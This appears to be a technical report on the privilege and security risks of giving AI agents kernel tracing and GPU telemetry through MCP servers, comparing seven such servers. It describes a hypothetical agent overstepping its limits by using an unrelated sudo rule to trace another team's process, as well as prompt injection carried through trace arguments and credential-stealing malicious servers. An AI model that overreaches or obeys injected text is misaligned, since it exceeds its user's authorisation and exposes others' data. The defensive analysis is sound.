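# Security and privilege risks of giving AI agents access to system-level telemetry and tracing

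## How an AI agent is connected to tracing and telemetry

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a software tool, reads the result and chooses its next call. Engineers have begun to give agents the tools that the engineers themselves use to find faults in their servers. Some of these tools supply telemetry, the measurements and event records that a running system produces. Others do tracing, which records individual events as they happen, such as a file being opened or a program starting. On Linux, the operating system of most servers, the most revealing tools work inside the kernel or inside other running programs, and installing them normally requires administrator privileges.

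Access to system-level tracing is useful to an agent because many faults don't show up on an ordinary dashboard. It is also risky because it connects a system that acts on text, and that other people's text can mislead, to privileges its user may not have and data that programs treat as private. How serious the risk is depends on how the components are connected, and above all on which process holds the privileges.

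### The kernel and its probes

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware, allocates memory and processor time, and runs in an unrestricted processor mode. All other programs run in user space, where the hardware keeps each one out of the kernel's memory and, unless the kernel arranges otherwise, out of other programs' memory. When a program in user space needs to open a file, send data over the network or start another program, it makes a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do it. In TechTarget's *Zero-code Kubernetes observability with eBPF demo*, Matt Grasberger describes the operating system as a chokepoint because applications written in any programming language have to make certain calls through it, where an observer can watch them.

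Linux runs every process under an account, and the kernel checks that account before granting a request. Root, the administrator's account, passes nearly all of these checks. Linux also divides root's powers into separate privileges called capabilities, so a process can hold one or two without the rest. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a separate set of files, process numbers and network connections. All containers on a machine, called their host, share its kernel, so a probe in the kernel can pick up events from every one of them.

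A probe is a point in the kernel or in a program where tracing code attaches. Tracepoints, one of the three main kinds, are probes that kernel developers write into the source code at fixed places. According to Debian's copy of the manual for bpftrace, a tracing tool, such fixed points may form part of a stable, documented interface. The tracepoint `sys_enter_execve` fires whenever a process makes the system call `execve`, which begins running a new program. Tracing code attached there can read the program's path and arguments. If a nightly job runs `tar -czf /backup/home.tgz /home`, the tracing code can read all of that text.

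A kprobe needs no preparation in the kernel's source code. According to *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, by Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu, the kernel copies the instruction at the chosen address and overwrites its first byte or bytes with a breakpoint. When a processor reaches the breakpoint, it saves its registers, runs the tracing code, executes the copied instruction and continues. Kprobes work on almost any kernel instruction, except those in the probing code itself and a few others. For example, a kprobe on the function `tcp_retransmit_skb` fires each time the kernel resends lost network data.

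A uprobe does the same to a program or library in user space. Dronamraju's example in *Uprobe-tracer* places a probe at the entry of `zfree`, the function that the command shell zsh uses to release memory. The trace shows each call with the process number, the processor, the time and the contents of a processor register. The same facility can copy text out of the program's memory. Grasberger explains that OpenTelemetry's eBPF-based monitoring program attaches uprobes to the encryption library because web requests are still readable there but already encrypted when they reach the kernel.

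### eBPF and bpftrace

Keniston and colleagues describe probes whose handlers typically sit in a kernel module, which is code that an administrator loads into the kernel. A bug in a module can crash the machine. eBPF, the Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel, removes most of that danger, and many current tracing tools depend on it.

*eBPF Documentation*, the project's own introduction, describes how an eBPF program is written, loaded and run. A developer writes the program, often in a form of C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, a compact instruction set independent of any particular processor. A process then passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. The kernel checks that this process runs as root or holds the capability CAP_BPF, though administrators can relax the rule for a reduced set of programs. The kernel's verifier then checks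 the program before it may run. If the program passes, the kernel translates it into the processor's own instructions and attaches it to the chosen probe, where it runs every time the probe fires.

The eBPF program sends its findings to user space through maps, which are data structures in kernel memory that both eBPF programs and ordinary processes can access. Maps belong to the whole host, according to the technical reference eBPF Docs, and several programs can use the same one. The collector is the privileged process that attaches the probes and records the events.

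The verifier is meant to keep faulty programs from crashing or hanging the kernel. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, it follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the range of values each register could hold. If a register could hold anything from 10 to 30 and the program branches on whether the value exceeds 20, the verifier checks one branch with a range of 10 to 20 and the other with a range of 21 to 30. If the program later uses that register as a position in a block of memory, the verifier allows the access only if the whole range falls inside the block. It also rejects programs that read uninitialized memory or contain loops it cannot show will end. Since kernel version 5.2, it has rejected programs that it cannot finish checking within a million instructions.

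The verifier does not check a program's purpose. *eBPF Documentation* says it "is not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing", so a program that copies every command line on the machine can pass as easily as one that only counts them. Tracing programs are also allowed to read memory that other kinds of eBPF program are not. eBPF Docs does not treat this as a security risk, because loading tracing programs requires root. This reasoning depends on whoever has root also deciding what to load.

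Few engineers write eBPF programs by hand during an incident. They use bpftrace, a short scripting language and tool that turns tracing requests into eBPF programs. The appendix *bpftrace One-Liners* in *Systems Performance*, a textbook by the engineer Brendan Gregg, includes a script that prints each new program with its arguments. With the small change of syntax that Gregg (2018) notes in a tutorial for newer versions of the tool, it reads:

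```
bpftrace -e 'tracepoint:syscalls:sys_enter_execve { join(args.argv); }'
```

The part before the braces names the probe, and the part inside is the action, which here joins the arguments into one line and prints it. bpftrace compiles, loads and attaches the program, and usually runs as root. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, a command that bpftrace starts through one of its options runs with the same privileges. A language model can write a line of text like this to make a request that once required a kernel module.

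### Two kinds of GPU telemetry

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computing in machine learning. Device readings show how busy a GPU is, how much of its memory is in use, its temperature and power draw, and which processes are using it. They come from NVML, NVIDIA's library for monitoring its GPUs. The open-source program gpu-mcp-server offers these readings to agents through four tools, one of which lists the processes on each GPU.

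Tracing CUDA calls can help explain why a GPU idled, which a utilisation reading cannot show. CUDA is NVIDIA's interface for programming GPUs, and software that uses it makes a library call each time it reserves GPU memory, copies data or launches a computation. Ingero (2026), a tracing tool, sets uprobes on the CUDA libraries and combines the results with Linux kernel tracepoints, so that GPU calls and processor events share one timeline. In its published sample output, a Python process launches 11,009 computations with a median call time of 5.2 microseconds, while a call that waits for the GPU to finish takes 142 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. The tool connects this wait with 23 scheduling events in which the kernel took the waiting thread off its processor.

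Ingero also extracts the names of Python files and functions, with line numbers, from the process's memory. Unlike a temperature or percentage reading, a CUDA trace can therefore reveal details of someone's code as well as its speed.

### The Model Context Protocol

A language model takes in and produces text, so other software has to carry its requests to a tracing tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that standardises how an agent's software lists and calls tools offered by separate programs. These programs, called MCP servers, carry out the calls. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted the protocol in 2024 and OpenAI and Google in 2025, and cites a count of more than 20,000 third-party servers by mid-2026. In the announcement of the protocol's current version (Model Context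 Protocol, 2026), Austin Parker of the monitoring company Honeycomb says agents make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries. This is the vendor's own figure, and it does not separate kernel traces from other telemetry.

Two messages do most of the work. With `tools/list`, the client (the part of the agent's application that speaks the protocol) asks a server what it offers. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The application passes these to the model, which chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. With `tools/call`, the client then sends the choice to the server. A call to an imaginary tool that watches for new programs would look like this, leaving out the version and client details that every request also carries:

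```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "watch_new_programs", "arguments": {"seconds": 30}}}
```

The tool returns its result as text, structured data or another format such as an image. It may also return an error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that clients should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. An agent whose bpftrace script fails to compile can therefore rewrite the script and send it again without human intervention.

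The protocol leaves much of its security to the people who build on it. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Servers must validate their inputs, control access and sanitise their outputs, but each server's developers have to write the code for this. Since the version of 28 July 2026, each request over HTTP names the tool in a header, so a gateway between agent and server can allow or refuse calls without opening the message. The name may be enough to judge a call to a tool with one narrow function, but it gives very little information about what a call will do if the tool accepts any bpftrace script.

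Clients and servers exchange these messages over one of two standard transports, stdio for local connections or Streamable HTTP for network ones. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* specifies that the client launches the MCP server as a subprocess and that the two exchange lines of text through the server's standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to a server that is already running, perhaps on another machine and for many users at once. The choice of transport affects the server's privileges, because a Linux subprocess runs under its parent's account unless something intervenes, while an administrator chooses a network server's account in advance.

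### One question, from the user to the kernel and back

Suppose an engineer logs in to a server under the ordinary account `dana` and asks an agent which programs are starting on that machine. The agent's application has a local MCP server with a `watch_new_programs` tool.

1. The application runs as `dana`. It has already launched the MCP server and fetched the tool's description, and it sends both the question and the description to the model.
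2. The model runs on its provider's computers and has no account on this machine at all. It replies with a request to call `watch_new_programs` for 30 seconds.
3. The application, still as `dana`, may show the request to the engineer and wait for approval. Then it sends `tools/call`.
4. The MCP server, as a subprocess of the application, also runs as `dana`. If it tried to load a tracing program itself, the kernel would normally refuse. In this set-up an administrator has written a rule for `sudo`, the command that runs other commands as root, and the server uses it to start bpftrace.
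5. bpftrace runs as root. It compiles the one-line script and loads it, the verifier passes it, and the kernel attaches it to `sys_enter_execve`.
6. A scheduled job under the account `backup` starts `tar`. The kernel runs the eBPF program in the middle of that system call. The eBPF program has no account of its own, and the job gets no notice of it.
7. bpftrace, as root, reads the event from kernel memory and prints it. The MCP server, as `dana`, wraps the text in a result, and the application passes it to the model, which writes the answer.

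The list in the answer has two limits, which the model may omit. It includes failed attempts, because the tracepoint fires when a process tries to start a program, before the kernel has found the file. It also leaves out programs that were already running. This disclosure is mild, since Linux by default lets any account list the command lines of running programs, and tracing adds only those that exit too quickly to be caught that way. But the contents of another program's memory could reach the agent by the same route.

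Designs differ most at step 4. An engineer can launch the whole agent as root, but this also gives root to every other local tool the agent has, including any that run shell commands. In Ingero, by contrast, only the command that records events needs `sudo`, and the MCP server reads the recorded events from a database. Over HTTP, `dana` may be using a server that runs as root on another machine. That server carries out requests with its own privileges, and how far `dana`'s permissions limit those requests depends on what the server checks.

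### Four ways harm can begin

An agent can overload a system by mistake, without an attacker being involved. Suppose an engineer asks why a server feels slow, and the agent attaches a kprobe to a function that the kernel calls a million times a second. Keniston and colleagues estimate that each hit takes 0.5 to 1 microsecond on a typical processor of 2005, which at that rate would consume between half and all of one processor core. An optimised kprobe takes about a tenth of a microsecond or less by their figures, which would reduce the load to about 10% of a core. The verifier checks that each run of the tracing code ends, but doesn't check how often the probe will fire.

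An agent can also do harm through prompt injection, in which it reads text written by someone else and takes it as an instruction. King and colleagues give the example of a harmless-looking document that directs the agent to run a shell command. Traces can also carry injected text, because anyone who can start a program on the machine can choose its arguments, and in the example above those arguments are copied word for word into the model's input.

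Overreach differs from both because the agent has understood its task and no outsider has interfered, but it exceeds what its user authorised in order to finish. For example, an agent asked to explain a slow job might find that it is not allowed to trace another team's process, and use a `sudo` rule meant for something else to do so. The three attacker models in King and colleagues' work all begin with a hostile person, so they cover neither overreach nor honest error. They do include a user who knowingly disguises a harmful request as an ordinary task. In that case the agent does what its user intends, and the question is who should have access to the agent.

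The last source of risk is the MCP server, which can cause harm even when the model behaves correctly. A flawed server might paste the agent's argument into a shell command without checking it, which lets anyone who controls the argument run their own commands. A malicious server can cause harm while still returning correct answers. King and colleagues describe a tampered package that reads credentials, writes them to a hidden file and posts them to an attacker, all during work the user legitimately requested. They built such cases by adding hostile code to 31 real third-party servers, each in its own container with made-up credentials. In a tracing server that runs as root, the same code would have control of the whole machine.

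## What the agent may ask for: fixed readings, prepared programs or its own code

The servers that connect agents to tracing tools differ most in how much of each request the agent writes. The most restricted servers let the agent pick a reading from a short list, while the least restricted accept a program from the agent and load it into the kernel. An administrator can review a fixed tool once, before any agent uses it, but when a tool accepts code, each call has to be judged separately.

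Seven published servers cover this range, and this section describes them in order of how much the agent may supply. The servers change quickly, so the table below gives the date of each description.

Four of the seven work only over stdio and have no login, so whoever controls the agent's application can use every tool the server offers.

### Fixed readings

gpu-mcp-server gives the agent the least room. Two of its four tools, `list_gpus` and `gpu_summary`, cover all the GPUs on the machine. A third, `get_gpu_metrics`, takes one GPU's number or identifier and returns its detailed readings, and `get_gpu_processes` lists the processes using the GPUs. According to gpu-mcp-server's *FAQ*, no tool can change a GPU's clock speed, stop a process or allocate resources.

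The server works only over stdio. Its developers plan to cover several machines at once in early 2027, probably over HTTP, and they accept that adding that transport will require them to design authentication.

### Queries over recorded events

Ingero's `trace` command saves events to a SQLite database, an ordinary file on disk, and the agent queries this database through the MCP server. Version 0.15.0 of Ingero, published on 7 May 2026, has ten tools. Most of the tools described in Ingero's directory entry return prepared reports. For example, `get_trace_stats` summarises how long each kind of CUDA call took, and `get_stacks` returns the chain of functions that led to a call.

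The tool `run_sql` is more flexible, because it accepts a query that the agent writes in SQL, the standard language for databases. Glama's *run_sql*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, gives its limits. The agent may use only the statement types SELECT, WITH and EXPLAIN, and each query may take 30 seconds. An answer contains up to 1,000 rows by default and 10,000 at most. The tool's description also includes the layout of the whole database, from which an agent could write this:

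```sql
SELECT comm, COUNT(*) FROM events
WHERE source = 3 AND op = 5 GROUP BY comm;
```

Ingero's main subject is GPU delays, but the query counts recorded program starts by program name. The agent can phrase its question freely, but only about events that a person chose to record. Glama's *query fleet* describes a related tool that also accepts SQL once an administrator has configured a group of machines for it.

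Ingero's blog post and README differ on where its MCP server runs. The post, *MCP as Observability Interface*, from about March 2026, places the server "inside the same process as the eBPF tracing pipeline", with no separate data layer. In the README for version 0.15.0, the server reads the database, and only the `trace` command needs `sudo`. The README is correct for that version. It is more recent, and the post's own instructions match it, since they start `ingero mcp` without `sudo`, on a file saved from an earlier investigation, while no tracing is running. All the commands belong to one program file, which may explain the post's wording. Because a newer version exists, an administrator should still check which user account the installed server runs under.

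Agents can reach Ingero over stdio or over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. The README describes no login for callers who use HTTPS.

### Prepared programs with parameters

Inspektor Gadget is an open-source collection of eBPF programs, called gadgets, for Linux and Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across a cluster of machines. Each gadget records one kind of event, such as DNS lookups (requests for the network address behind a name), and labels it with the container it came from. Inspektor Gadget's MCP server turns each gadget into a separate tool and generates the tool's parameters from the gadget's metadata.

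In the README's example, an agent investigating failed DNS lookups calls `gadget_trace_dns` for 10 seconds on the namespace `default`, a named division of the cluster. It then repeats the call for `kube-system`, the namespace where Kubernetes keeps its own components. The agent chooses the namespace and duration and can filter the output, but other people wrote the code that runs in the kernel.

The server can find gadgets in Artifact Hub, an online catalogue, in which case it registers more than 30 tools, ranging from one that lists open network connections to one that captures traffic protected by SSL/TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. According to Inspektor Gadget's source code, the server accepts only official gadgets from the catalogue unless an operator changes a setting. An operator can narrow the choice further with `-gadget-images`, an option in Inspektor Gadget's *Installation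 Guide* that registers only the gadgets the operator names. Two more tools manage Inspektor Gadget itself: `ig_deploy` installs, upgrades or removes it, and `ig_gadgets` stops gadgets that run in the background or fetches their results.

Inspektor Gadget's server uses stdio by default and can also run over HTTP. In March 2026 its README warned that the server had no built-in authentication and recommended placing a proxy with its own login in front of it. The `-token` option identifies the server to Kubernetes but does not identify the server's callers.

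Microsoft includes Inspektor Gadget in AKS-MCP, its server for managing clusters on the Azure Kubernetes Service. The current *AKS-MCP* README lists one tracing tool with nine gadgets. These gadgets can watch DNS lookups, network connections, opened files, started programs, signals and system calls, rank the busiest files and connections, or capture network packets. The agent chooses a gadget and an action, such as running it once or continuously. An administrator can restrict the server to certain namespaces, and commands time out after 600 seconds by default. The server also cuts off gadget output above 64 kilobytes, according to Sarfraz in *Observe Smarter*, a Microsoft post from August 2025.

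AKS-MCP's `call_az` and `call_kubectl` tools accept whole Azure and Kubernetes command lines, not just parameters. With write access, the agent can use them to start any containers the user's permissions allow. If the cluster also accepts privileged containers, an agent that cannot change a gadget's code could install a different tracing program instead.

Microsoft has also narrowed the ways to reach the server. In mid-2026, *Connect your Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) cluster to AI agents* still described a shared server reached over HTTP, with OAuth login off by default. The current README lists support only for stdio and one trusted user, who signs in to Azure beforehand. The server does not check callers individually. According to the README, anyone who can call its tools has the full Azure and Kubernetes privileges of the account it runs under.

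### Scripts and programs the agent writes

With ebpf-mcp-tracer, the agent writes its own bpftrace scripts, but it can attach them only to probes on a list. Glama's *ebpf-mcp-tracer* describes three tools:

- `list_probes` searches the probes that the kernel offers.
- `validate_script` checks a script against the server's rules and compiles it without attaching it.
- `run_trace` attaches a script, collects events for up to 60 seconds, detaches it and returns the events as structured data.

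The list of places where a script may attach consists of text patterns in one of the server's source files, and the developer deliberately leaves out wildcards. To let agents trace outgoing network connections, for example, an administrator would add a pattern that matches only `kprobe:tcp_v4_connect`. The list limits where a script attaches, but the agent still decides what the script reads and prints, apart from certain functions that the server blocks.

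bpftrace also refuses its most dangerous functions unless someone starts it with the option `--unsafe`, which this server never uses. One of them, `system`, runs a shell command. Another, `override`, makes a kernel function return a value that the script chooses. The server works only over stdio, and its developer warns against adding a network port without first designing access control.

MCPtrace accepts any bpftrace script and runs it as root through `sudo`. According to its documentation (eunomia-bpf's *MCPtrace*, last updated on 1 October 2025), the server does not validate scripts and relies on the AI client to write safe ones. The agent starts a script with `exec_program`, which returns an identifier, and passes that identifier to `get_result` to collect the output. The server allows each script 60 seconds and stores up to 10,000 lines of output. It deletes old results after an hour,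 according to eunomia-bpf's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for coding agents that work on the project.

These limits cover a script's duration and output but not the load it creates. eunomia-bpf's *Security Considerations for MCPtrace* states that the server sets no limit on processor time or memory, so a script attached to a busy kernel function could slow the machine for a full minute. The document advises users to review each generated script before it runs, which has to happen in the agent's application because the server has no validation step. The server uses stdio, and its developers list proper authentication among their future plans.

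ebpf-mcp lets the agent supply the most, because it accepts compiled eBPF programs. *eBPF MCP*, by the GitHub user sameehj, describes a `load_program` tool that takes either a compiled file on disk or a program encoded as text in the call. An agent that uses a file from disk may be loading code it has never read.

A second tool, `attach_program`, connects the program to a kprobe, a tracepoint or XDP. XDP is a point in the kernel where a program can drop or rewrite network packets as they arrive, so an agent using this server can interfere with traffic as well as observe it. The README lists the kernel's verifier among the server's controls, along with resource limits and checks on file paths, but the verifier does not examine what a program is for.

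The server removes an agent's programs when the client disconnects, unless someone has pinned them, which makes the kernel keep them. Callers connect over HTTP and present a bearer token, a secret string that the installation stores in a file. The instructions provide one token per server, so the server cannot distinguish between callers who use it.

| Server | Date of description | What the agent supplies | Main limits | How callers gain access |
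|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpu-mcp-server | Undated, with plans for 2027 | A choice of reading and GPU | Four fixed tools | Local stdio, no login |
| Ingero | Version 0.15.0, 7 May 2026 | Report settings or an SQL query | 30 seconds and at most 10,000 rows per SQL query | stdio, or HTTPS with no login described |
| Inspektor Gadget | README of autumn 2026; authentication note of March 2026 | A gadget, its parameters and filters | Official gadgets by default; optional shorter list and read-only mode | stdio by default; no built-in login over HTTP |
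| AKS-MCP | README of autumn 2026 | One of nine gadgets with settings; also Azure and Kubernetes commands | Read-only by default; optional namespace limit; 600-second timeout | Local stdio, using the user's Azure login |
| ebpf-mcp-tracer | README of autumn 2026 | A bpftrace script | Listed probes; blocked functions; 60 seconds | Local stdio, no login |
| MCPtrace | 1 October 2025 | Any bpftrace script | 60 seconds; 10,000 lines of output | Local stdio, no login |
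| ebpf-mcp | README of autumn 2026, naming version 1.0.2 | A compiled eBPF program | Kernel verifier; resource and path checks | Bearer token over HTTP |

Risk follows this order only roughly, since a prepared gadget that captures the contents of encrypted connections can reveal more than an agent's own script that counts system calls. The order is a better guide to how much an administrator can know in advance about what the agent may request. An administrator can read through every kind of request that gpu-mcp-server allows in a few minutes, but there is no complete list of possible requests for MCPtrace or ebpf-mcp.

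### Three meanings of "read-only"

Several of these projects describe a tool or a setting as read-only and offer this as a reason to trust it. The term can stand for three separate claims:

- The tool does not alter the target. A call leaves the observed system's data, settings and running programs as they were, apart from the computing time it uses.
- The tool needs no privilege. Every process that helps to answer the call could do its part under an ordinary account, without root or any capability.
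- The tool reveals nothing sensitive. The answer contains only what the person asking is already entitled to see.

These claims are independent. For example, Linux keeps scrambled copies of users' passwords in `/etc/shadow`. A program that prints this file changes nothing, but it needs privilege to open the file and reveals sensitive data.

Developers of an MCP server can use the standard annotation `readOnlyHint` to claim that a tool alters nothing. In *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, Stacklok, a company that maintains a registry of MCP servers, takes the annotation to mean that the tool doesn't write to external state. Stacklok proposes checking source code before accepting such labels. Even an accurate label doesn't show what privileges the tool needs or what its output reveals.

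#### Altering the target

gpu-mcp-server's readings meet this standard, since each call only collects measurements. Ingero's SQL queries also leave the GPU and its programs alone, because they concern events already on disk. Whether the database itself is safe from changes depends on how the server enforces its rule. In SQLite, a statement that begins with WITH can end by deleting rows, so a check on the first word would be too weak. Opening the file in read-only mode would prevent such changes.

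Live tracing changes the system it observes. A kprobe temporarily overwrites an instruction in the kernel, and each event delays the program that caused it. Engineers normally still call tracing read-only if the traced program gets the same results, which is true of most tracing.

One of ebpf-mcp's labels may not meet even the looser standard. The README labels the tool `stream_events` as "CAP_BPF (read-only)". The tool reads events from buffers in kernel memory, including ring buffers, which keep a single reading position. If the agent reads a ring buffer that belongs to another monitoring program, it moves that position forward and the other program misses those events.

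Inspektor Gadget's `-read-only` option, which is off by default, depends on how developers have annotated each tool. The README says it restricts the server to non-destructive operations. In the source code, the option removes every tool annotated as not read-only. A tool with no annotation remains available, even though a comment beside the code says the server skips such tools.

#### Needing privilege

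gpu-mcp-server can usually make this claim too, because NVIDIA's library normally gives device readings to ordinary accounts. For Ingero, the claim is true of the queries but not of the recording that supplies them.

For Inspektor Gadget, the claim is false wherever a gadget runs, because some process has to load eBPF code into the kernel. Inspektor Gadget's *Security Guide* explains how to give the MCP server a restricted Kubernetes account and combine it with `-read-only`. The agent can then still trace, but it cannot install or remove Inspektor Gadget, which requires cluster administrator privileges. The restriction applies to the MCP server's account, while the components already in the cluster keep the privileges that tracing requires.

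The README of ebpf-mcp-tracer describes `list_probes` as a "read-only listing" of kernel probes. Listing probes changes nothing and reveals little, but the process that answers the call holds root or the equivalent capabilities because it also runs the traces. The label on ebpf-mcp's `stream_events` makes the required privilege clearer by including the capability next to the word "read-only".

eunomia-bpf does not describe MCPtrace as read-only, but it makes a similar promise: "AI never gets root access." The model indeed never receives the password. It does write the scripts that bpftrace runs as root.

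#### Revealing something sensitive

None of these servers can guarantee this on every machine. Even gpu-mcp-server lists the processes on each GPU, and on a shared machine some may belong to other people. Ingero's database includes program names, container identifiers and the names of functions in the traced code. Ingero's developers warn in their blog post that CUDA traces can expose timing, memory layouts and details of a model's architecture. Inspektor Gadget's SSL/TLS gadget is designed to collect the contents of other programs' connections.

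The README of ebpf-mcp-tracer advises administrators who are adding a probe to the list to confirm that the probe allows only read-only tracing and, separately, that nobody can use it to leak secrets from one process to another or to slow a busy system.

#### AKS-MCP's switch to read-only

The three meanings differ in ordinary use of AKS-MCP. The server starts by default in read-only mode, which cannot install Inspektor Gadget. Sarfraz therefore sets the access level to `readwrite` and limits the server to two namespaces, one for Inspektor Gadget and one for a demonstration. The agent then installs Inspektor Gadget. Sarfraz writes that users can then "safely switch" to read-only access, because capturing live traffic does not require write access.

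The read-only switch stops the agent from using its ordinary tools to create or delete things in the cluster, but adds no limit on what the agent can see. The tracer stays installed with its privileges, and the agent can still start the tracer's gadgets, including the one that captures network packets. An agent that has never had write access can also start them if an administrator has installed the tracer by hand.

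Even AKS-MCP's limit on changes has a gap, going by the README's list of tools. An operator can turn on an older set of Kubernetes tools, and one of these, `kubectl_diagnostics`, is listed as available at every access level. Its functions include `exec`, which runs a command inside a running container, and `cp`, which copies files into or out of one. The README mentions a read-only filter for two other tools in the set but none for this one. An agent able to use `exec` could delete a program's files while the server was in read-only mode.

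Microsoft now makes a much weaker claim for these access levels than it did at first. *Announcing the AKS-MCP Server* (2025) presented `readonly`, `readwrite` and `admin` as access control that further protects operations. The current README calls the setting a guardrail for an assistant that misinterprets a request, and warns that it is "not a security boundary" against a deliberately malicious caller. Even a server with only one trusted user can face malicious calls, because prompt injection can let an attacker choose what that user's agent does.

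## What agents can diagnose with this access

The most detailed accounts of agents diagnosing faults from low-level traces come from the makers of the tracing tools. The makers picked the cases, so these accounts show what kinds of fault a trace can expose, but not how often agents succeed. Independent researchers have tested agents on hundreds of faults, but mostly with ordinary metrics and logs.

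### A slow data loader

The DataLoader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gathers samples into batches for the GPU, using extra worker processes if the programmer asks for them. A user reported that it was far slower than direct indexing, in which a program takes each batch straight from an array in memory. Ingero's *What Happens When an AI Agent Gets Kernel-Level GPU Traces* reproduced the problem on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 and found the DataLoader 114 times slower.

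They recorded 3,807 events over 77 seconds. Of these, 3,676 were context switches, in which the kernel takes one thread off a processor and runs another. Most of the rest were CUDA calls, including 14 that copied data and took 31.5 milliseconds each on average. The developers then started Ingero's MCP server on the saved database and questioned Claude, Anthropic's model, which made three main calls:

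1. `get_trace_stats` returned the number of events of each type and their typical and longest durations.
2. `get_causal_chains` returned 40 sequences in which Ingero's software had already linked slow CUDA calls to context switches. The switches per sequence rose from 34 to 319 during the recording.
3. `run_sql` counted the events by process name. Nearly all belonged to the main Python process, and the DataLoader's workers also appeared.

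Claude concluded that four workers and the main process were competing for four processor cores, so data reached the GPU late. It recommended reducing the number of workers to two, or using direct indexing for data that fits in memory. According to Ingero, the analysis took less than 30 seconds.

A utilisation reading would have shown only that the GPU was often idle. Ingero's *124x Slower* covers another trace of the same problem, in which GPU utilisation fluctuated between 0% and 30%. A slow disk could produce the same figures. The trace helps narrow down the cause because it also covers the processes that prepare the data.

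Claude's advice to use direct indexing would work, but its explanation, that workers compete with each other, probably misses the main cause of the delay. In the second set of measurements, direct indexing took 0.39 seconds and the DataLoader took 48.49 seconds. The published code for the slow run doesn't set the number of workers, and PyTorch's default is zero, so competition between workers can't explain the delay. Using four workers reduced the time slightly, to 43.29 seconds.

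The recorded delays are also too short to explain most of the 77 seconds. If the 401 microseconds that Ingero gives for an average context switch is time off the processor, the 3,676 switches add up to about 1.5 seconds. The 14 copies add less than half a second. Claude also wrote that copies of batches under 100 megabytes should finish in microseconds, but the link to an RTX 4090 carries at most about 32 gigabytes per second, so copying 100 megabytes takes at least 3 milliseconds.

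A more likely cause is the way the DataLoader builds a batch. According to PyTorch's documentation, automatic batching passes a list of individual samples to a function that joins them. The benchmark's batches have 1,048,576 rows, so the function must join more than a million small pieces, while direct indexing takes one slice. Ingero's second post does list this joining among the causes, along with shuffling, which the benchmark applied only to the slow run. Users in the PyTorch forum thread *Dataloader much slower than manual batching* had also identified the joining step as slow without needing a kernel trace, and they worked around it by selecting whole batches at once.

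### vLLM and Microsoft's clusters

Ingero's other main demonstration concerns vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users at once. The developers reproduced an incident for Ingero's *Agent + MCP + eBPF* in which one request blocked all others for 9 to 11 seconds. The request was for eight answers, with the probabilities of 20 alternatives at each step of the text.

Claude diagnosed a stall in vLLM in 47 seconds, using a saved trace of 10,869 events. The kernel had taken vLLM's main thread off the processor 5,347 times, for a total of 18.4 seconds. Claude attributed the stall to other processes competing for the processor and recommended reserving cores for vLLM. Its diagnosis left out the request that triggered the stall.

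A later post, Ingero's *MCP Shows What the Agent Did. eBPF Shows Why the GPU Stalled*, covers another session with the same trace. The agent first queried a metrics server, which showed GPU utilisation at 96% throughout the stall. That would have suggested a healthy, busy GPU. The agent then turned to the kernel trace and attributed the delay to a process that prepares text for the model. vLLM's thread had been in `futex_wait`, where a thread sleeps until another thread wakes it, often by releasing a lock. The agent again recommended reserving cores, though this may do little for a thread that is waiting for a lock. Ingero reports that in a separate vLLM case, Claude did trace a slow first word to the calculation of probabilities.

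Microsoft's examples come from its own software. Sarfraz asked GitHub Copilot, connected to AKS-MCP, to check Inspektor Gadget for connection problems. Copilot found that one component was using an outdated port for its metrics, which the developers had missed during a recent migration. It then traced the system calls of one pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, and found a cache-related permission error that inaccurate logging had hidden in some environments. In a third test, Copilot left a gadget running in the background to record DNS lookups slower than one second. A few minutes later, it retrieved a list of these lookups and the pod responsible for each.

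Of these demonstrations, the permission error makes the strongest case for tracing, because the system calls were accurate where the program's own logs were wrong. An agent could probably have found the outdated port from the configuration alone. Sarfraz doesn't report how often Copilot raised false alarms.

### Independent tests

*OpenRCA* (2025), a benchmark from Microsoft and two Chinese universities, contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems and more than 68 gigabytes of recorded telemetry. An agent receives a 30-minute window and has to name some or all of three things: when the fault began, which component caused it and why. An answer counts only if every requested part is right. In January 2025, the best agent solved 11.34% of the failures.

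Newer models do better, but by less than their progress elsewhere might suggest. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) ran OpenRCA's own agent with GPT-5.2, which solved between 11.4% and 29.4% of the cases, depending on the system. The paper also cites RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into step-by-step workflows and solves about 39% when weighted by the number of cases. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reached 43.9% with a design that keeps most of the telemetry away from the model.

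Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) also uses recordings. Its 59 tasks are snapshots of failed Kubernetes systems, which the agent explores through a command line. An agent that misses any root cause scores zero for that attempt, and one that names extra causes loses part of its score. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads a later Artificial Analysis ranking, which includes GPT-6 Astra, with 56.2%. Longer investigations did not produce better answers in the May results. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%.

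Vendors report much higher scores on their own tests. In Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.967 out of 1, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score 1.000. The gap between 56% and 97% for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that scores depend heavily on which faults are tested and how answers are marked. Operators can't use either figure to estimate the success rate on their own systems.

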